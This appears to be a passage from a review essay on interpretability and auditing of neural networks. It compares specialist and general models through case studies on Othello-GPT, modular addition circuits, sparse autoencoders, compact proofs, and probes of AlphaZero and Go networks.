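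Interventions supported this. Adding the direction for "this square is mine" to the activations changed the network's predicted moves as if the disc on that square had changed. In the variants, directions from the classic probe worked almost as well as the variants' own. Someone who understood how the network represents a classic board would not have to start again for the second game. If related domains share this much, the work of interpreting a general model may grow much more slowly than the number of domains.

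A second set of rules did add something new to understand, namely how the network decides which rules apply. Many sequences of moves are legal in both classic Othello and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced this decision to a short path through the network. The fully connected part of layer 4 produces a signal about the squares that differ between the two boards. One attention head in layer 5 (a component that moves information between positions in the sequence) passes the signal on, and the fully connected part of layer 5 processes it further.

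To test this path, the researchers steered it while the network processed sequences that fit both games. They measured how the network divided probability between moves legal only in classic Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Without steering, the classic moves received 48%. Steering towards classic raised this to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering a different attention head in the same layer had no effect.

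Disabling the path hardly affected ordinary performance, as the total probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An auditor who checked only whether the network usually made legal moves could easily overlook the mechanism. A single-game network has no such mechanism, which is a better argument for specialists than the small loss in probe accuracy.

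The mechanism also differed between pairs of games. DelFlank games soon become recognisable, because only about 19 of 20 million random ones would still be legal in classic Othello after ten moves. On the rare longer sequences that fit both games, the network mostly behaved as if it were playing classic Othello. In layer 5, the classic probe was about 99% accurate on these sequences, while the DelFlank probe was only about 67% accurate, despite being accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. Steering in layer 5 no longer changed which rules the network followed, but steering in layers 2 and 3 did. Steering in these earlier layers also raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy in layer 5, to 77% when applied in layer 2.

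If every pair of domains needed its own way of resolving conflicts, auditing work would grow quickly, since twenty domains form 190 pairs. A large model might instead learn one general mechanism for recognising context, and most domains may rarely conflict. *MetaOthello* cannot settle this because it tests only pairs of games, mixed in equal proportions, and one network design. Its games are also so similar that they could count as variety within one domain. A harder test would train networks of the same size on chess alone and on chess mixed with something unrelated, then compare how well researchers could interpret how each network plays chess.

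### When narrow data are not enough

A specialist and a general model can be compared at equal skill only if the specialist can learn the task. In their paper on narrow AI, Michaud and colleagues constructed a task that networks learned only when trained on broader data. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the network must determine whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Four simple tasks each cover four positions, and a composite task covers all 16. Digits at the start of the string indicate which task applies.

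None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned it, usually within 200 million examples. Both groups saw 2,000 examples of the composite task at each training step, so the difference did not come from seeing it more often per step.

Michaud and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The first hidden layer could learn whether each group of four positions contains an odd number of ones, and the second could combine the four answers. The network would then not have to learn the pattern across all 16 positions at once. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than networks with one, and 19 of the 40 networks with one hidden layer succeeded. If the explanation is right, broad training also produces intermediate results that a person could name and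 look for with probes.

That last step is an inference, because the paper does not measure interpretability. Michaud and colleagues also call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. Their result is still a problem for a simple version of the case for specialists, in which removing other subjects from the training data produces an equally capable network that is easier to read. Without those subjects, a network might fail to learn some skills.

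Developers could then train a general model and cut it down. This would be easy if each skill occupied its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated composite tasks, then tried to keep one skill and remove the other by pruning, which deletes neurons that matter little to the desired task. The networks had dense connections with no obvious structure, and the two skills were often entangled. Even after the team pruned as much as they could without permanently losing the first skill, a little more training often restored some of the second. The degree of entanglement depended heavily on the random seed, so an auditor who understood one network could not assume that another trained the same way had the same layout.

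Further training with a penalty on groups of weights helped. The penalty was

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights and constants $\theta_i$ that belong to one neuron. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero instead of making every weight slightly smaller. Training on the desired task with this penalty left the network with sparse connections, and after pruning, the researchers could no longer restore the unwanted task. A sparser network should be easier to trace. It was the penalty that made the network sparse, though, and developers could apply a similar penalty without narrowing the data.

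The researchers also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. When the task was to recognise handwritten even digits, pruning a general digit classifier reached the required accuracy of 97% with smaller networks and fewer examples than distillation did. For predicting Python code, pruning the small language model Llama-3.2-1B was also more efficient than distilling a new model or training one from scratch.

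Deleting random parts of Llama-3.2-1B worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, once the pruned models had trained a little more. The pruning method had apparently not found a separate set of "Python neurons". A specialist made this way may be smaller than the original without cleanly isolating one skill. Michaud and colleagues did not test how much the pruned language models could still do outside Python, so these models may not have been narrow in ability.

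### Narrowing the dictionary instead of the model

Researchers who want to understand how a model handles one domain can leave the model general and narrow the tool they use to inspect it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two general language models, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, as the models processed about 195,000 medical questions and answers. It compared these autoencoders with GemmaScope, a public set trained on broad text for the same models.

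The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variation in the activations with similar numbers of active entries. Language models also performed better when the researchers replaced the original activations with the medical dictionaries' reconstructions than with the other dictionaries' reconstructions. The researchers also tried to predict each dictionary's errors from the activations with a simple linear formula. Errors that can be predicted this way suggest that the dictionary missed features of the kind it is meant to find. The medical dictionaries' errors were harder to predict, so these dictionaries had probably missed fewer such features.

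The medical dictionary had entries for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear, while examples from GemmaScope on medical text included the word "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an". O'Neill and colleagues scored how well each label predicted when its entry would be active, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their examples, the medical entries scored 0.91 to 1.00 and the GemmaScope entries 0.91 to 0.99. The labels were about equally accurate, but a doctor checking a diagnosis would learn much more from the medical ones. Two dictionaries can therefore have similarly high shares of correctly named features and still differ greatly in usefulness.

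Across a larger sample, the medical entries scored higher on average, but some of the gap could come from dictionary size, because the medical dictionary had about 65,000 entries and the GemmaScope dictionary had about 32,000. The gains in explained variation are more convincing because they appeared across several sizes and levels of sparsity.

The Gemma models had the same weights in both cases, so these gains did not come from training a specialist model. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and when it is trained on broad text, many of them go to patterns that are common everywhere. Some of the difficulty of interpreting general models may therefore come from trying to describe everything at once. If a study compared a specialist model and a dictionary for its domain with a general model and a broad dictionary, part of the specialist's apparent advantage would come from the dictionary.

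The choice of training text creates a blind spot for audits. O'Neill and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that dictionaries trained on general text lacked features for refusing requests, while dictionaries trained on chat data had them. A dictionary trained on medical text could likewise miss a fault that appears only when a user asks about something else. With a specialist model, the auditor at least knows which domain to cover first.

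Auditors of a general model can use a broad dictionary and a narrow one together. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) keeps a broad dictionary and trains a second one on whatever the first fails to reconstruct in a chosen domain. The second dictionary captured features that the first had missed, while modestly increasing the number of active entries. An auditor could add such dictionaries one domain at a time, but would still have to guess which domains might contain the fault.

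## Case studies with a known right answer

Researchers can rarely check an explanation of a network against a known right answer. They come closest with networks trained on one small, fully specified task, such as adding two numbers or making legal moves in a board game. They can run every possible input for addition and compute the true board position after every move in the game. If narrow training makes networks easy to interpret, these networks should be easy to interpret.

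The answer key gives the right output for each input, but many different procedures give the same outputs. Researchers still have to determine empirically which one a network has learned. For modular addition, they were still disputing this almost three years after the first detailed explanation appeared.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number $p$, as the hours do on a clock. If $p = 7$, then 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network saw 30% of them in training. Based on its dimensions, it has about 227,000 parameters.

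The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, the number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The middle of the network then combines the two inputs according to the standard identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

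The last step gives every candidate answer $c$ a score. Apart from a weight for each frequency, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens for every frequency at once when $c$ is the right answer. The table shows the calculation for $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$.

| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
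|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answers with one frequency, but 3.5 higher with all three, because the cosines add up at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. When $p$ is 113, a single frequency would leave a margin of about 0.0015, which is why the network needs several. It used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

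The evidence for this account is strong by the standards of the field. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 respond almost entirely to one frequency, and when Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons with the matching formulas, the network's error rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing everything except those five cut its error by 70%.

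The same work is also relevant to audits. For thousands of passes through the training data, the network answered its training questions perfectly but failed on new ones. Then its accuracy on new questions jumped, a pattern called grokking. The researchers found that the circular mechanism had been forming steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while the test results hardly moved. Examining the internals therefore revealed the capability before testing the outputs did. However, the measurement relied on the five frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have made it at the time without already knowing which frequencies the network would end up using.

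### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and showed that similar networks can do something else. They worked with $p = 59$ and varied how freely the attention mechanism could operate. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. Networks with attention fixed at a constant value instead took the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

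$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions of the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line whose direction depends only on the sum, so the network can find the answer by working out which thin slice of the disc contains the midpoint, hence the name pizza. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are, and this shows up as an extra factor in the score:

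$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For 5 and 4 with $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the factor is 0.90 and makes little difference. For 5 and 2 it is 0.22, so the frequency $k = 1$ contributes very little. The frequency $k = 2$ can compensate because its factor for the same pair is 0.90.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. Whether a network was closer to the clock or the pizza depended on its width and attention strength, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy, so accuracy alone could not have distinguished them.

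Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. The test for a clean circle was strict, so some of the networks that failed it may have been close. Still, the task can be written in one line of algebra, and nobody had explained how most of these networks solved it.

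The early accounts also skipped a step. They described what went into the middle layer and what came out, without saying how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for pizza networks. Each neuron has its own offset $\phi$, and together the neurons approximate the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

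Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, as in numerical integration. In the network studied most closely, the sum of these areas differed from the true integral by 3–5%. This explanation also showed why the complete outputs of the supposed pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula. Weaker signals at twice each main frequency filled in the cases where the pizza score was low. The label "pizza" described the largest part of the computation but left out these weaker signals, which made the network more reliable.

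McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of numbers, but with blurred edges, and the answer lies where the sets overlap.

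In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons that shared a frequency in one clock network and one pizza network, both trained by Zhong's team. In both networks, the inputs to such a group formed the same flat disc, as the pizza account predicts. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the formula for the scores still holds, but the network computes the scores differently from how the first explanation described.

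Multiplication modulo $p$ was a harder case for a while, because networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing the weights with the numbers in their usual order instead of ordered by logarithm. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, and modular arithmetic has logarithms too. For example, when $p = 7$, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 5 equal to $3^5$ and 4 equal to $3^4$. Their product is therefore $3^9$, which equals $3^3$ because the powers repeat every six steps, and $3^3$ is 6 modulo 7. When the numbers are reordered by logarithm, the network's weights show a few clean frequencies, as they do for addition.

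### Rival accounts of the same networks

Researchers disagreed more fundamentally about how networks combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Given two of the 120 possible reorderings of five items, the network must output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that such networks convert each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices.

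In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup but reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from one very simple case. Instead, they found neurons that sorted permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put item 1 in position 5. A typical neuron adds one number for each input permutation, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the coset. When it doesn't, the neuron may fire. Twenty-five facts of the form "item $i$ is not in position $j$" are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

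They backed this up with interventions on 128 networks. One intervention replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. This should help if the computation depends on whether the two numbers cancel, since a ReLU discards half of the cases where they don't. Accuracy stayed perfect and the average error fell from about two in a million to almost nothing, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

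The result was less decisive than it looked. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts described something true about individual neurons, but that neither explained how the neurons worked together. They also repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results again favored that explanation. Interventions can refute an explanation, but passing them supports it less than it seems to. This is worrying for auditors who rely on interventions in larger networks, because they won't have a second explanation to compare.

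### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggested a stricter test of understanding. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove a minimum level of accuracy without trying every input. The more they understand, the shorter the proof can be and the closer its guarantee can come to the true accuracy. They must assume that any part they do not understand reduces accuracy as much as it possibly could.

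One case study used 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, so the largest gets most of the weight, and the network copies the number it attends to most.

| What the proof uses | Computing steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it checks all 16.8 million inputs | About $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
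| The network's division into three separate paths | About $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on the size of the numbers | About $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. That is an impressive result from a modest amount of understanding. But a guarantee of 95.3% still allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, and an auditor would want to know whether any of them are on inputs that matter. The third proof guarantees a lower accuracy than the second, even though it uses more of the explanation.

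Gross and colleagues trace much of the loss to small irregularities in the weights that fit no explanation. Each has little effect in practice, but a proof must allow for their errors all adding up in the same direction, and that allowance grows with every matrix multiplied. When the researchers simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The network had only one layer and used only attention. The proof for the addition network has the same weakness. Yip and colleagues could guarantee only that the integration error was below 48–70%, depending on the frequency, although the actual error was 3–5%.

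Wu's team used such proofs to test the rival explanations of the permutation networks. They trained 100 networks on reorderings of five items and turned each explanation into a proof. The coset explanation never guaranteed accuracy above 0%. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half the networks it guaranteed 0%, and many of the networks where it failed turned out to work differently. A low guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, since the translation into a proof may have been too conservative. But Wu's team claims to understand only about half of the networks, all of which had the same design and task.

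### What understanding cost

The addition network is probably among the most closely studied neural networks of its size, and explaining it took several teams and several years. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis needed "significant amounts of manual effort". Stander and colleagues note that they had every possible input, a small network, and a branch of mathematics that supplied the right concepts in advance. They still found the work hard, and the circuits surprised them.

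Most of those advantages came from the task. This favours specialists, because proofs like the ones above need an exact definition of a correct answer, and no one can write one for "respond helpfully to the user". But not every specialist task has such a definition. Chess has exact rules but no usable formula for the best move, and biology has no complete list of what makes a protein work. The evidence also doesn't show that a general model would be harder to interpret when doing arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work in which one language model reused a single addition mechanism for sums, months and weekdays.

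### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, the original version of the Othello networks described in the previous section, has 25 million parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the addition network. Li and colleagues (2023) trained it on random legal moves, and more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. Judging whether a move is legal requires knowing which discs are where, so Li's team looked for that information in the network's activations.

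Li's team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, according to the summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Probes that powerful might have been computing the board state themselves rather than reading it from the network, so the team edited the network's activations until the probe's output showed a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to match the new board, even for positions that no legal game could reach.

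So the network used the board, but apparently in a form that a simple probe could not read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the fault was in the question. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it stores each disc as "mine" or "yours" for the player to move, the same labels that worked in *MetaOthello*. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc is then

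$$\text{colour} = m \times t$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why it succeeded. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg asked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards, and simply adding or subtracting the probe's direction changed the predicted moves.

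As with modular multiplication, the network had a simple representation that looked complicated when described in the wrong terms. Any Othello player would start with the labels "black" and "white", but these did not quite match the network's representation, which is a warning about relying on experts' categories. The mismatch was easy to fix in this case because a small change to the labels was enough, and the researchers could check the result against the true board.

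Singh and colleagues also trained probes on the activations after layer 5, where accuracy was 99.4%. They then deleted the directions that the probes used and trained new probes, which did no better than guessing. At that layer, at least, the network holds only one linear copy of the board, which an auditor would welcome. By contrast, deleting the buzzsaw direction in the CoinRun network left it with other ways to detect buzzsaws.

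### Many local rules

Knowing that the network stores the board does not explain how it updates the board or finds the legal moves. A programmer would find legal moves with one general rule, which checks each of the eight directions from an empty square for a line of the opponent's discs with one's own disc at the end. The network seems to use many narrower rules instead. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found neurons that each deal with a small part of the board. One neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. It doesn't check who owned those discs, so it can't be the whole rule for flipping them, and other neurons must correct it when it is wrong.

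Singh's team automated the search for such rules. For every neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Rules describe layers 5 and 6 better than the other layers, so this figure overstates how well they describe the network as a whole. A neuron could also be included in the 45% with almost 30% of its variation unexplained.

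The rules nevertheless capture much of what the well-explained neurons contribute to the network's predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons altogether.

A finer test gave a weaker result. For each square, the team chose a pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal line, and switched off the neurons whose rules matched it. If those neurons were the whole mechanism, the network should have stopped predicting the move when only that pattern made it legal. Excluding squares near the centre, the move lost at least 99% of its probability in 7.7% of such positions, compared with 0.8% of control positions, where a different pattern made the same move legal. This roughly tenfold difference shows that the rules pick out relevant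 neurons. But the move kept more than 1% of its probability in over 90% of the positions where only the chosen pattern made it legal, so other mechanisms must contribute.

Whether a network applies one general rule or thousands of overlapping local rules matters more for finding faults than for describing normal play. An auditor could check a single general rule once. With many local rules, an error in a rare corner position could be confined to a few neurons, and the rest would look fine.

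### Why a probe can find what a dictionary misses

Othello is an unusually fair test of whether sparse autoencoders can find features without labels. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Robert_AIZI reported training a sparse autoencoder on Othello-GPT and finding only 9 of 180 board-state features among those it learned. The 180 features are the three possible states of each of the 60 squares that start empty. Linear probes can recover nearly all of them from the same network.

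Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of comparison into a standard way to score dictionaries. They used Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, a language model trained to predict the next character in chess game records. Karvonen had earlier shown that linear probes can recover both the position of the pieces and an estimate of the players' skill from Chess-GPT. The skill estimate helps the model predict whether the next move will be a good one. Since a program can compute the true board after every move, facts such as "there is a knight on F3" can serve as the answer key.

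Their first score, coverage, takes each fact $g$ in turn and finds the single dictionary entry $f_i$ that matches it best:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(f_i, g)$$

Here $G$ is the list of facts. $F_1$ is high only if the entry is active nearly always when the fact is true and rarely when it is false. The second score, board reconstruction, can use several entries to identify one fact. For each fact, it uses the entries that are almost never active when the fact is false, counts the fact as true whenever any of them is active, and compares the resulting board with the real one.

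The two scores can differ a great deal. Suppose one entry is active when there is a knight on F3 and the king has castled, and another when there is a knight on F3 and the king has not castled. Neither gives false positives, but if each covers half the cases, each has an $F_1$ of 0.67. Coverage for this fact is therefore 0.67, while board reconstruction is perfect. The best dictionaries that Karvonen's team trained did not match linear probes.

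Part of the reason is that a probe is trained to find a single fact, while a sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild all of the activations with little total activity. The description that uses the least activity is not always the one a person would choose. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "B4 is mine" and "C4 is mine". When both are true, the activations contain $u + v$. A dictionary with one entry for each square needs a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2 to rebuild this. A dictionary with a single entry in the combined direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds it just as well with only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Neighbouring discs often belong to the same player, so training can reduce total activity by merging their entries.

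Board facts are also poorly suited to a method that relies on features being rarely active. Every square is in some state at every move, so a dictionary with one entry for each fact would always have about 60 entries active. Fewer entries can cover the same board if each represents a common local pattern. The information about B4 may then be spread over dozens of entries, and a probe could recover it by adding them up even though a search for a single matching entry would fail.

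Othello-GPT learned one game from one kind of data, and a dictionary of its features still missed the most obvious facts about that game, so broad training does not explain these problems. Researchers noticed the omission because they already knew which facts the dictionary should list. For most other specialist models, they have no known answer to check a dictionary against.

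## Probing chess and Go networks for human and alien concepts

Researchers who study strong chess networks can draw on an unusually rich expert vocabulary. Over centuries, players have named concepts such as pins, passed pawns and king safety, and programmers have written code that computes many of them. Researchers have no formula for the best move to check an explanation against, but if a ready-made vocabulary makes specialist models easier to interpret, the advantage should be visible in chess.

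One of the most closely studied chess networks belongs to AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays better than any human. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. To choose a move, AlphaZero uses the network in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations.

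### How researchers probed AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network alone, without the search. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. They took many from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with handwritten formulas for things like king safety, mobility and threats. They programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether the player to move has both bishops.

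They computed every concept for positions from human games, using up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it. The main part of the network has 20 blocks, each containing two layers, and produces 16,384 activations after each block. For a concept with value $c_n$ in position $n$ and activations $z_n$, the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

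This formula leaves out a small penalty on $b$. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the activations and is less likely to compute the concept on its own. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also applies the function $\sigma$.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, at each block, at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps. They displayed each concept's scores in a "what-when-where plot", a grid with network depth along one axis and training time along the other. The score is $r^2$ for concepts with a range of values and, for yes-or-no concepts, accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1.

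The grid has two baselines built in: the raw input at depth zero and an untrained network at training step zero.

### What the probes found

The probes could read many concepts easily. They predicted Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its separate formulas, with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten blocks once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. They also accurately detected whether the player could capture the opponent's queen. The probes' score for detecting whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move kept rising throughout the network, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. Probe scores for many concepts began to climb at around 32,000 training steps, and a second training run gave very similar plots.

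Other concepts were hard to read. Scores were low for many concepts about pawns, and a few concepts scored near zero everywhere. The probes may be part of the reason. Pawns usually outnumber each other type of piece, so information about them may be spread over many activations, while the penalty allows the probe to use only a few.

Probe scores for threats, piece imbalance and the difference in piece counts peaked in early blocks and then fell sharply. The network may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Either way, an auditor who probed only the last block would miss concepts the network computed earlier.

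McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when players are in the middle of exchanging pieces, so its formula can ignore such captures. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take them into account. A human label can therefore be slightly wrong for a network, and looking at the errors can show why.

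The researchers warn that these results show correlation, not causation. Interventions are harder than in Othello because chess concepts are entangled. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. The researchers could have edited the activations instead, but they point out that this might push the network into states it never normally enters.

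The researchers did test whether human concepts could predict the network's estimate of the result. They fitted a simple formula to that estimate at different points in training, using only the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece. After about 128,000 training steps, the formula's piece values approached those that players commonly use. Piece imbalance had almost no weight in a similar formula, which fits with its disappearance from the network's later blocks. This evidence is closer to what the network does, but it is still correlational.

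### Naming concepts is not the same as reading the network

For most concepts, scores stopped rising at around block 10 of 20. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a shorter version of the same study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) conclude that their list of concepts covers only the earlier part of the network. The later blocks must be choosing moves or computing things not on the list. The researchers also broke the activations into components without using labels, but could not explain most of the components in later layers.

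So the probes could read many of the more than one hundred human concepts well, but these concepts did not explain how the network picks a move or reveal all the differences in play between training runs. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs on a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, where experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply 86–89%. The plots for different runs look much alike, and an auditor could not have predicted these preferences from them.

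A rich vocabulary therefore helps researchers name part of what a network represents, which is useful but falls far short of making the network readable. This also applies to some general models. McGrath's team mention language models whose activations reproduce the grammatical structure of sentences, so linguists' categories can help name what those models represent. Chess is more distinctive in that a program can label any position automatically and with little computation.

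### Go players' comments as labels

Some concepts that Go players use, such as *sente* (roughly, having the initiative) and good and bad "shape", would be very hard to define with exact rules. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) therefore took labels from people's written comments on games. They collected 10,000 games with comments by volunteer reviewers, who had to be stronger than the players they reviewed. The 9,524 games on full-size boards had 458,182 comments. For each position with a comment, the probes had to predict which of 30 common Go terms the comment contained.

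The researchers probed two networks. One had learned to imitate human moves and played at a good amateur level, and the other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program that learned by playing itself. They measured each probe by the chance that it scores a position whose comment uses the probe's term higher than one whose comment does not. Random guessing gives 0.5.

"Pincer", an attack on a stone that approaches a corner, had the highest score in both networks, 0.91. "Ko", a repeating pattern of captures, scored 0.80 in the imitation network and 0.86 in the stronger one. "Atari", a threat to capture, scored 0.69 and 0.73. The word "up" scored only 0.56 and 0.58, probably because people also use it in ways unrelated to Go.

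Average scores for the 30 terms were 0.68 and 0.70. When the researchers instead used simple rules to detect patterns such as walls and eyes on the board, the averages were 0.96 and 0.98. Much of this gap must come from the labels. Reviewers often don't mention an atari because everyone can see it, and they discuss things that never happened in the game. A probe trained on such labels cannot score perfectly even if the network represents the concept perfectly.

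As a control, Tomlin and colleagues trained probes to predict 60 ordinary words. These were generally harder to predict than the Go terms, but "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms. The network presumably has no concept of the word "opponents". Reviewers must use it more in certain kinds of positions, and the probe detected those positions. Any Go term with a similar score could be predictable for the same reason, even if the network has no concept of it.

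Probes detected the rule-based patterns best in early layers and the terms from comments best in later ones. This suggests that human language may describe deeper parts of a network than simple rules can, although average scores of about 0.7 are weak support for that. For most terms, probes also worked slightly better on the stronger network. This is mild evidence against the idea that networks become harder to read as they become more capable, but the two networks also differed in design, training and input.

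### Comparing what a network represents with what it does

In the board game Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, 2022) studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays on a 9-by-9 board. They used both probes and behavioural tests to study nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. One is the "bridge", two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces.

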